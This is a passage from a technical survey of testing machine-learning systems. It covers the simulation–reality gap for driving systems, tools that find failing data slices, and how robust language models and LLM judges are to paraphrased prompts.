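A failure in a simulator may not occur on the road, which wastes engineers' time, and a pass may not hold there, which gives them false confidence. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of running matching scenarios with a small model car on indoor tracks: entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual objects inserted into the real sensor data, and with no simulation. Differences in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Of the three methods that used simulation, the one that kept the real sensor data best reproduced the real car's failures. This fits the argument about cameras, but results from a model car on a track a few metres wide are weak evidence about motorways.

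Other drivers are also hard to simulate. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), popular simulators usually control them with simple rules or by replaying recorded movements. A replayed car doesn't react when the automated car brakes, so a run can end in a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

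Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as perception and safety outcomes together. They conclude that even combining measures doesn't establish which differences change the verdict of a test. UN Regulation No. 157 leaves this question to the manufacturer, who may use simulation as evidence for approval but must show that its results agree with physical tests for the scenario concerned.

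## Slices: finding failing subgroups after the fact

Testers choose pixel balls, scene categories and scenario parameters before they run a test. They can also run the network on a large set of labelled photographs first, then look for what its mistakes have in common. If many of the missed pedestrians are holding umbrellas, the tester has found a class that was missing from the scene model.

Researchers call such a class a slice. In a well-known case, a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) points out that the patients without drains are the clinically important ones. The network's average accuracy hid the problem, and the labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed.

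### A formal definition

Let *D* be the test set and *g* a membership function, which gives 1 for images in the group and 0 for all others. The group is a slice if

$$S_g=\{x\in D: g(x)=1\},\qquad |S_g|\ge m,\qquad \text{err}(S_g)-\text{err}(D\setminus S_g)>\delta$$

where err is the error rate. The tester chooses the minimum size *m* and the gap δ. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use a gap of 10 percentage points of accuracy. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which deals with data in tables, also requires the difference to be statistically significant.

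Suppose a network fails on 500 of 10,000 photographs, including 50 of the 200 that show a pedestrian with an umbrella. The error rate is 25 per cent for the umbrella photographs and 4.6 per cent for the rest, so the umbrella photographs are a slice. The network handles three-quarters of them correctly, so they are not a homogeneous class, and a single test from the slice would probably pass.

The set of all 500 failures also fits the formula and is perfectly homogeneous, but it is useless because nobody can tell whether a new photograph belongs to it without checking whether the network fails on it. The set is like the target that Hamlet and Taylor's archer paints. Researchers therefore also require a slice to be coherent, meaning that a person can say what its members share, but the formula doesn't include this requirement.

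### Searching among embeddings

The last layer before a network's scores turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a network fails more often on one subgroup of a class than on the rest, the subgroup's embeddings must be distributed differently. The network's answer depends only on the embedding, so if pedestrians with and without umbrellas had the same distribution of embeddings, the network would miss both equally often.

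The trace can be weak, because a gap of 20 percentage points guarantees only that the two distributions differ in at least a fifth of their probability. The other four-fifths may overlap completely.

GEORGE trains an ordinary classifier, compresses its embeddings to a few dimensions, and divides the images of each category into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, then splits the clusters further because standard methods often missed small ones, which were frequently the rare groups with poor results. On four image tasks, the error rate of the worst cluster was a much better guide to the error rate of the worst true subgroup than the overall error rate was. Retraining the network to do well on its worst cluster reduced the error rate of the worst subgroup by 22 per cent on average, compared with 51 per cent when retraining used the true subgroup labels.

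d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, skip the clusters and search directly for a region where the network does badly. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of example *i* and ℓᵢ its loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), they look for a centre μ and a radius *r* that solve

$$\max_{\mu,r}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{with}\quad k_i=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\|x_i-\mu\|^2}{r^2}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i k_i\ge S$$

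Without the minimum size *S*, the region could shrink to the single worst image. The developers set *S* at 2 per cent of the data for images and 5 per cent for other data. After finding one region, the program reduces the losses there and searches again.

For a model that judges whether English product reviews are positive, the first region contained Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were nearly all mislabelled, such as a complaint labelled as positive, so reading them would have revealed little about the model. The results were more ambiguous on a question-answering task and on chest X-rays.

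The tool Domino uses embeddings from a separate model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar embeddings. It then assumes that the data come from several hidden groups and looks for the groups that make the data most probable. For an image with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and predicted label *ŷ*, group *j* contributes

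$$P(S_j)\;P(z\mid S_j)\;P(y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0, Domino groups images only by appearance. As γ grows, images with the same kind of mistake end up in the same group. Suppose the network labels 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another as cyclists. The label "cyclist" then makes an image fit the first group 4 times better than the second at γ = 1, and about a million times better at γ = 10. To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common category, and picks the closest phrase from a long list.

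### Starting from descriptions

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) instead describes the images before grouping them. A GPT model proposes properties of the main object, the background and the whole picture, lists possible values for each property, and assigns the values to every image. A program then searches for combinations of values on which the tested network performs poorly. People can read the resulting slices, but, as with scene categories, the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty properties with four values each give 80 single values, 3,040 pairs and 72,960 triples.

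HiBug2 saves time by dropping every combination with fewer than ten images. Adding a condition can never enlarge a group, so HiBug2 can also skip all narrower versions of that combination. For example, if only eight photographs show a wheelchair user, it skips every combination that includes wheelchair users.

Lists of properties work less well for object detection, where a mistake often depends on how objects relate to each other. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify what hides the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to write hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the description, from 0 to 1. The tool keeps a hypothesis if the detector's error rises with the score.

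The newest of these methods, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties such as "medium size" and then choose a category from these predictions alone. It changes one predicted property at a time, measures how much the final answer changes, and clusters the misclassified images by the properties with the largest effects. In one group of misclassified landbirds, the network had wrongly predicted "medium size", a property found almost only in waterbirds in that data. This explanation comes from the network's own calculation, whereas Domino's phrases come from a second model that has no access to it.

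### Planted slices and precision-at-10

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's weaknesses, so researchers plant slices and count how many a tool recovers. The tool ranks the images in each slice it finds, and the usual score, precision-at-10, is the fraction of the top ten that belong to the planted slice.

Suppose the planted slice consists of umbrella photographs. If slice A has seven umbrellas in its top ten and slice B has two, the researcher keeps the better match and records 0.7. Umbrella photographs outside the top ten don't affect the score, and neither do useless slices, so a tool that returns slice A and 19 meaningless groups still gets 0.7. Keeping only the best match also inflates the score by chance. If umbrellas appear in 10 per cent of the images, the best of 20 random groups scores about 0.3 on average.

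Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each, they made a subgroup rare in the training data, tied it to a misleading feature such as a chest drain, or gave it many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, recovered the planted subgroup in 36 per cent of cases, and earlier methods did so in at most 23 per cent. A simple baseline that sorts images by correct and predicted label did better than Domino's grouping method on subgroups tied to a misleading feature.

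Konforti and colleagues compared several tools on the same concept bottleneck networks. In the Waterbirds dataset, species and background usually match, so birds on mismatched backgrounds form the planted slices. They also used CelebA (faces), MetaShift (cats and dogs) and MNIST-Sum (pairs of handwritten digits to add).

| Precision-at-10 | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
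| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE had a considerable advantage because the properties these networks predict include the ones that define the planted slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and blonde hair in CelebA. A developer looking for an unknown weakness would not know which properties define it.

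The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Domino scored 0.53 on Waterbirds when Konforti and colleagues ran it on an ordinary network, but Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 on the same data set. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched images in which the background usually matched the species, so birds from the failing groups were rare. In the official validation images, species and background are not linked.

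For object detection, Zhang and colleagues asked three experts to define slices from the real mistakes of several detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to them. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, and a language model rated 36 per cent of them relevant to the experts' slices. GH-ESD returned 102, with 74 per cent rated relevant. However, the researchers had replaced every prediction outside the experts' slices with the correct answer, which removed the scattered, unrelated mistakes that make the search hard in practice.

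To count false alarms, a researcher must know all of a network's weaknesses. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) created known weaknesses using artificial pictures of squares, circles and other shapes. They mislabelled chosen groups in the training data until the network failed on almost every picture in those groups and succeeded on 99 per cent of the others. They could then calculate a false discovery rate, the share of reported slices that match no real weakness. Real networks rarely have such clear-cut failures, so their weaknesses may be harder to detect.

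### What people conclude from a slice

Before acting on a slice, a developer has to describe what its examples have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 slices for five kinds of object, such as trains and broccoli. Twenty came from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot (a clustering tool by Plumb and colleagues), and 20 were random samples of misclassified images.

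Fifteen computing students each saw 12 slices of up to 20 images, without knowing which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Johnson and colleagues then searched for other photographs that matched each description and ran the network on them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

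| Slices from | Correct descriptions | Images fitting the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. The students found the tools' slices easier to describe than random mistakes, but a description that fitted more of the images in its slice was no more likely to be correct. Across both tools' slices, 61 per cent of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60 per cent of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. All three students who saw the same slice gave equivalent descriptions in only a quarter of cases.

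The study was small, and its result may overstate how well Domino works because Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find the new photographs, and Domino uses CLIP to form its slices. They also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, so the study provides little evidence about rare groups. There seems to be no published replication.

Plumb and colleagues explain how a coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a network recognises 90 per cent of zebras photographed with people. A tool that looks for errors may return a slice containing only the 10 per cent that the network misses. A developer who sees only these images could conclude that the network always fails on zebras photographed with people.

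Automatic names can be worse. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino's phrases gave "man" as the cause of the errors, and another tool, Bias-to-Text, gave "native". HiBug2 quotes an earlier tool's label, "a photo of setup by banana". In Domino's own tests on photographs, the correct name came first for 35 to 41 per cent of the planted slices, depending on the type of slice.

### Slices that appear by chance

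Some slices look bad only because the tool examined so many. Suppose a network has no weak subgroups at all and fails on 5 per cent of every kind of image. A tool examines 1,000 possible slices with 50 images each. The expected number of failures per slice is 2.5, but the actual numbers vary:

| Failures among 50 images | Probability for one slice | Expected number among 1,000 slices |
|---|---|---|
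| 6 or more (12%) | 3.8% | 38 |
| 8 or more (16%) | 0.32% | 3 |
| 11 or more (22%) | 0.003% | 0.03 |

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tool would report about 38 weak slices, and about three of them would have more than triple the average error rate. Smaller slices are more prone to chance results. A slice of ten images, the minimum in HiBug2, has a 9 per cent chance of at least two failures, an observed error rate of 20 per cent or more. HiBug2 reported about 500 error slices for CLIP, and some of these may be due to chance.

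*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares three remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of slices, which gives 0.005 per cent here, so a slice with a sample of 50 needs at least 11 failures to be flagged. This removes nearly all false alarms but also most real findings. If the network fails on 15 per cent of some group, a sample of 50 from that group has only a 12 per cent chance of containing at least 11 failures.

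The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. With 1,000 slices and a limit of 5 per cent, it reports the 20 most suspicious slices if each has a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least as bad by chance) of 0.1 per cent or less. Alpha-investing tests slices one after another, and each test uses up some of the allowed error, so it works well if the most promising slices come first.

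These corrections require the number of slices tried. Spotlight can place its centre anywhere among the embeddings, and a person who browses mistakes considers many patterns without counting them. In such cases, testing the suspected slice on new images is simpler. A network that fails on 5 per cent of a group has a 3.8 per cent chance of six or more failures in 50 new images from that group. If it fails on 15 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent. The new sample also gives a fairer error rate, because the tool picked the original slice for its many failures.

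### Failures that the search can't reach

Sohoni and colleagues' argument that a failing group must leave a trace applies only to the network's own embeddings, because CLIP's don't depend on the network under test. If CLIP gives two groups the same embeddings, Domino can separate them only by their labels and the network's mistakes. But in practice, the network's own embeddings often work worse than CLIP's. In tests with trained networks on photographs, their mean precision-at-10 was nearly 15 points lower. The gap was much smaller for slices with a misleading feature, probably because a network that relies on such a feature, like a chest drain, has to represent it.

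No method can find a group that is missing from the test images. If one photograph in 2,000 shows a wheelchair user, a test set of 10,000 contains about five, which is below most minimum slice sizes. HiBug2 tries to predict failures outside the test set by replacing values in known slices with others. Developers can use such a prediction to decide which photographs to look for, but they still need the photographs to test it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses may also be incomplete.

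An empty report from a slice-finding tool is therefore weak evidence that a network has no bad subgroups, especially since Domino missed almost two-thirds of the planted slices in its own evaluation. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend using them alongside standard tests on accurately labelled, representative data.

### From a slice to a new category

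*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses. A developer should then check each hypothesis on all available examples that fit the description, including those the network gets right. For the umbrella slice, the tester would write down "pedestrian holding an umbrella" and collect new photographs that fit, without looking at the network's answers. The number of photographs needed depends on how small a difference matters, which a later section covers.

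If the network fails unusually often on the new photographs, umbrellas belong in the scene model, as snow did in Cheng and Yan's refinement. Developers also know which training images to collect or emphasise. Zhang and colleagues tried emphasising images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. They measured a detector's average precision for bicycles, a score that rewards finding objects without false alarms. Ordinary further training on bicycle pictures raised the score from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that gave more weight to images matching the slice raised it to 33.6.

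## Paraphrases as test classes for language models

A tester who asks a language model "Can I leave my car there overnight?" and gets a correct answer would like to assume that the model also answers correctly however else the question is worded. The test class is then a paraphrase class, a set of differently worded texts taken to ask for the same thing. Such classes look easier to define than classes of images because people can usually tell whether two sentences mean the same thing.

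### Sameness of meaning as an equivalence relation

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two sentences as equivalent if a reader could infer each from the other in the given context. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equivalent answers to "What is the capital of France?" If inference means strict logical entailment, this relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it divides texts into classes that don't overlap. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) gives a short proof for the relation "true exactly when the other is true". To be useful, that relation has to hold in every possible situation. If it only had to hold in the actual world, "Paris is the capital of France" and "Ice floats on water" would be in the same class because both are true.

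For questions, the strict version would require the same correct answers in every situation. Few ordinary rewordings meet this standard, so researchers relax it. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) reviews a definition that requires only approximate equivalence. *Reluctant Paraphrase* accepts a pair if every situation that makes one sentence true also makes the other true, even if the reverse doesn't hold. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, regards "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" as approximately equivalent in many settings. By the same reasoning, "My dog is sick" is approximately equivalent to "My poodle is sick", but a chihuahua is not a poodle. Approximate equivalence is therefore not transitive, as with numbers that differ by at most 2.

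A longer chain can reverse the correct answer. Suppose a hotel's chat assistant must apply the rule that guests may use the car park from 6 a.m. to midnight.

| Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Can I leave my car there overnight? | no |
| Can I leave my car there at night? | depends on the hours meant |
| Can I leave my car there after dark? | depends on the hours meant |
| Can I leave my car there in the evening? | yes |

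Many people would accept each question as a rewording of the one above it. If accepted pairs always belonged to the same class, the first and last questions would too, but they have different correct answers. The correct answer has to change somewhere along the chain, but nobody can say exactly where.

Programs that group texts have the same problem. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar use a smaller language model to judge whether two answers imply each other. In a check of 300 answers, its accuracy was 92.7 per cent on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. They treat equivalence as transitive, so to save time their program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class. But the model's mistakes can make its judgements non-transitive, and the classes can then depend on the order in which the program processes the answers. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't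 match C, starting with A gives two classes and starting with B gives one.

*A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) uses transitivity to create extra training data, labelling two texts as paraphrases if a chain of paraphrases connects them. The developer can limit the length of the chain. Without a limit, this method would label all four car park questions as duplicates.

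A tester can avoid such drift by basing every rewording on the original text and comparing it with that text. The resulting classes overlap, like the balls around images, but none contains a long chain of rewordings.

The tester must also decide what "the same" refers to. An annotation scheme in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) doesn't count "I want some fresh air" and "Could you open the window?" as paraphrases, because they share a purpose but not a meaning. Wahle notes that "Can you pass the salt?" and "Please pass me the salt" work as paraphrases in conversation, although one is formally a question. An assistant that controls house windows should take the same action for both sentences in the first pair. A tester therefore needs texts that require the same response, whether or not a linguist would call them paraphrases.

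The model under test can't be used to decide which texts are paraphrases. *All or None* (2024) tentatively defines paraphrase by a model's own probabilities for the next piece of text. Classes defined this way would be nearly uniform by construction, even if the model confused "before" with "after".

### Changes that should and should not alter the answer

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software without looking inside it. It includes two kinds of metamorphic test. An invariance test changes the text in a way that should not change the output. A directional expectation test changes the text in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one.

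They applied CheckList to three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text as positive or negative, and to research models, including some that decide whether two questions are duplicates. The table gives results for Google's sentiment service and for RoBERTa, one of the research models.

| System | Change | Expected result | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | one place name replaced by another | same sentiment | 20.8% |
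| Google | negative phrase such as "You are lame." added | not more positive | 34.6% |
| RoBERTa | two neighbouring letters swapped | same verdict | 12.0% |
| RoBERTa | a name changed in only one question | not duplicates | 30.1% |
| RoBERTa | "before" in one question, "after" in the other | not duplicates | 34.4% |

RoBERTa was 91.3 per cent accurate on the ordinary test set for duplicate questions. Tests in which the answer should change balance invariance tests, in which it should stay the same. A model that ignored the difference between "before" and "after" would pass many invariance tests, just as a network that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust.

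CheckList also tests transitivity. If a model classifies question *a* as a duplicate of both *b* and *c*, it should classify *b* and *c* as duplicates too. The two research models broke this rule in 9.7 and 8.5 per cent of cases. But some of these failures may be correct answers, for the same reason that the chihuahua and the poodle don't match.

Testers can also keep the wording and change the layout, or reorder the options of a multiple-choice question. Reordering can change the correct output from "2" to "4", so the tester has to compare the chosen options rather than their numbers.

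In 2018, Ribeiro and two colleagues published semantically equivalent adversarial rules, general replacements such as "What's" for "What is" that keep the meaning but change a model's answer to some inputs. Melanie Sclar and colleagues later found that formatting choices irrelevant to the task affect the accuracy of language models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's input changes for large language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

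### Rewording benchmark questions

Testers now usually have a language model write the paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for five rewordings of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave 34 models the original questions and the rewordings, kept the answer options in the same order, and always took each model's most probable answer.

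On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. It gave three different answers to 2 to 5 per cent and four to less than 1 per cent. Most models were also less accurate on the rewordings. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one did better. The size of the drop matters more than this count, because each score averages thousands of questions and varies so little between random selections of rewordings that a small drop is enough to count as worse.

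The ranking of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and found values above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among models with more than 15 billion parameters (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51). Five of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, as if they chose the same option every time. A model that does this satisfies the uniformity hypothesis for nearly every paraphrase class, even though its answers are useless.

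Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions during training, which would help them only with the original wording. Older benchmarks did show more losses, but with six benchmarks the correlation was not significant. Flawed rewordings could also explain the losses. The evidence that the rewordings kept the meaning is only indirect. For example, average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth rewording, but both could have been slightly worse questions than the original. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which could alter the task in HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks models to choose the right continuation of a text. They plan to check the rewordings by hand in later work.

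### Five ways of rewriting an instruction

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 12,000 instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, in ten ways each. The rewrites used five strategies: paraphrasing, adding unrelated background, changing the style, adding ambiguity, and adding typing errors. One model answered all 132,000 originals and rewrites, and another scored the answers from 1 to 100.

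If μ is the average score of an instruction's 11 versions and σ their standard deviation, the best straight line through the results was

$$\mu = 93.6 - 1.083\,\sigma$$

An instruction whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 has an expected average score of 88, compared with 72 for a standard deviation of 20. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law of prompt stability. It is partly arithmetic, because scores can't exceed 100 and a group that averages 98 can't contain many low ones.

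Not all of the five strategies preserve the meaning of the instruction, although they are described as semantically equivalent. If an instruction asks for exactly ten examples and the ambiguous version asks for "roughly" ten, an answer with nine examples is wrong for the first and acceptable for the second. The spread of scores therefore mixes sensitivity to wording with real differences between the tasks.

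Xie and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites instructions to include technical terms and explicit directions, such as a request for a step-by-step derivation. On code-writing tasks, it reduced score variance by 40.7 per cent. The directions narrow what counts as a good answer, so the tool mostly changes the test class and leaves the model unchanged.

### Instructions for judge models

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to rate the answers of others. The judge then serves as the test oracle, and the wording of its instructions affects its ratings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took established instructions and had a model write four variants of each. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". Three people compared each pair of instructions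 and rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, a high score that still allows for some differences.

Five judge models then rated the same answers under all five wordings. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

| Who rated, and how | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|
| Judge models, same wording five times, temperature near 0 | 0.89 |
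| People, different wordings | 0.80 |
| Judge models, different wordings, temperature near 0 | 0.40 |
| Judge models, same wording five times, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and near 0 the model almost always chooses the most probable text. The third figure is the average over eight tasks and five models. Elsewhere, Subasic and colleagues give 0.24 for the same comparison. By either figure, the model judges were far less consistent than the people, who used the same reworded instructions. Agreement was highest (0.69) for judging whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence and lowest (0.26) for judging the general quality of a dialogue.

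Rewording could also change which model ranked best. In a comparison of four models on questions about short texts, 43 per cent of the positions in the ranking changed between wordings, while none changed on one set of dialogues. Each comparison used only 100 answers, so models of nearly equal quality could easily swap places.

Subasic and colleagues recommend using several wordings and taking the rating that more than half of them produce. On one data set, these ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63, compared with 0.42 for the original wording alone. But in tasks with more than two possible ratings, only 59 per cent of the cases had such a majority. The improvement may partly come from leaving out the hard cases.

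### A study that found no reliable shift

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how models choose between a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged. In one question, the model chooses whether to move a dog in a waterproof coat or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. To check that the results didn't depend on wording, the researchers had a model reword all 285 questions. Two other models judged whether each rewording kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally, and differed substantially from the original. These models rejected 23 rewordings. The researchers read 50 of the rest and found no change of meaning.

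Four models answered the remaining 262 questions four times in each wording. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal.

| Model | Original | Reworded | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

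Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift. But the questions come from only 34 basic situations, so the intervals are wide, and the result for Jev is compatible with a fall of 22 points. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rewordings they tested.

### Uniformity when answers are random

At ordinary settings, a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the study by Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 changed its choice at least once in four attempts on 35 per cent of the original questions. Gaudel's formula assumes that an input either passes or fails, so for such a model a tester has to restate it in terms of probabilities.

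Many texts can express the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar therefore add up the probabilities of all outputs *s* that share a meaning *c*:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)$$

In their example, a model outputs "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so the answer Paris has probability 0.9. The uniformity hypothesis for a paraphrase class *D* then becomes

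$$\forall x,x'\in D,\ \forall c:\quad P(c\mid x)=P(c\mid x')$$

A model can meet this condition and still be wrong often. If every wording of the question produces the wrong answer "London" one time in ten, the class is uniform, but a single test will probably pass.

The restated hypothesis also changes what counts as evidence against it. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8 in wording A and 0.6 in wording B. Two answers to the same wording can differ by chance, and so can answers to different wordings:

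| Two answers | Probability that they differ |
|---|---|
| both to A | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 |
| both to B | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 |
| one to each | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 |

If a tester asks each wording once and the answers differ, that is weak evidence that the wording caused the difference. Two answers to the same wording differ with an average probability of 0.40. The probability of a given answer is 0.8 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, so changing the wording adds only 0.04, the square of the difference.

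It is better to repeat each wording and compare the rates of correct answers. If the tester asks each 100 times and gets 80 and 60 correct answers, the gap is very unlikely to be noise. If both wordings had a true rate of 0.7, a gap in rates at least that large would occur less than once in 300 such experiments. With ten answers to each wording and 8 and 6 correct, it would occur nearly half the time.

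Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise but hides the probabilities. If a rewording lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to 0.49, the output flips. A much larger drop, from 0.95 to 0.55, leaves the output unchanged.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings seem to conflict, but the four studies didn't measure the same thing.

| Study | What changed | Check on meaning | Measure |
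|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | benchmark questions | indirect | questions with more than one answer |
| Xie and colleagues | instructions, some made vaguer | distances between texts | spread of quality scores |
| Subasic and colleagues | instructions for judges | people | agreement on each rating |
| Li and colleagues | choices between two actions | two models, authors read 50 | average share of one choice |

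An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. If a rewording switches 30 answers from one choice to the other and 30 others in the opposite direction, the share of each choice doesn't move. In one experiment, Lunardi and colleagues found that individual answers often changed while the ranking stayed almost the same. Averages and individual answers therefore measure different things, and a user who asks one question cares more about the individual answer.

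The number of rewordings matters as well. In the experiment by Lunardi and colleagues, the share of questions whose answer changed rose with each rewording added, so the figure of 15 to 30 per cent, measured with six wordings, would probably be higher with twelve. The tests described earlier, which damaged both pictures and questions, showed the same effect on a larger scale.

Fleiss' κ can also be low when a user would see mostly matching verdicts. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to 95 of 100 cases under each of two wordings, and the verdicts match in 92 cases. Chance alone would produce about 90 matches, so κ is 0.16. A similar effect may explain why, in yes-or-no tasks in the study by Subasic and colleagues, verdicts under the original instructions matched those under the majority of the wordings in 94.7 per cent of cases, while κ was about 0.21.

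Unchecked rewordings can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. If 3 per cent of rewordings changed the correct answer, and these errors were independent, 14 per cent of questions with five rewordings would have at least one faulty one. That is close to the lower end of the range that Lunardi and colleagues report. Their figures don't show how many rewordings were faulty, so a tester can't attribute all the changed answers to the models.

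The models differ too. The benchmark study used models from 2024 or earlier, whereas Li and colleagues used models from 2026. Because the tasks also differ, comparing the two studies doesn't show that newer models are less sensitive to wording. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, but they report how far the two models agreed with each other, which doesn't show how much either depends on wording.

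### What an average over wordings supports

If a tester reports that rewording changes a model's answer in 2 per cent of cases, the figure applies to the particular questions and source of rewordings used. It can help compare two models tested on the same texts. It can also show a developer that a one-point difference on a benchmark may depend on the wording of the questions.

The average estimates how often the model will fail in use only if the rewordings resemble what users write. GPT-4o mini's tidy sentences may not resemble those of a hurried guest asking about the car park. The average also doesn't show how the changes are distributed across questions. A figure of 2 per cent could mean that every question has a small chance of a different answer, or that one question in fifty changes its answer with every rewording.

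It also doesn't cover kinds of rewording that the tester left out. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which was sensible because a misplaced "not" reverses a question. But in the CheckList tests, the two research models failed to recognise 82 and 89 per cent of pairs like "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" as duplicates. Newer models may handle negation better, but paraphrases without negation can't test this.

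## Sampling inside a class when its members differ

A tester who gives up the uniformity hypothesis can still use a class as a stratum, a part of a population that gets its own sample. One passed test is then weak evidence about the other members, but many random tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate θ of the class.

### The limit after *n* clean tests

If the network fails on a share θ of the class, *n* independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would still have a 5 per cent chance:

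$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

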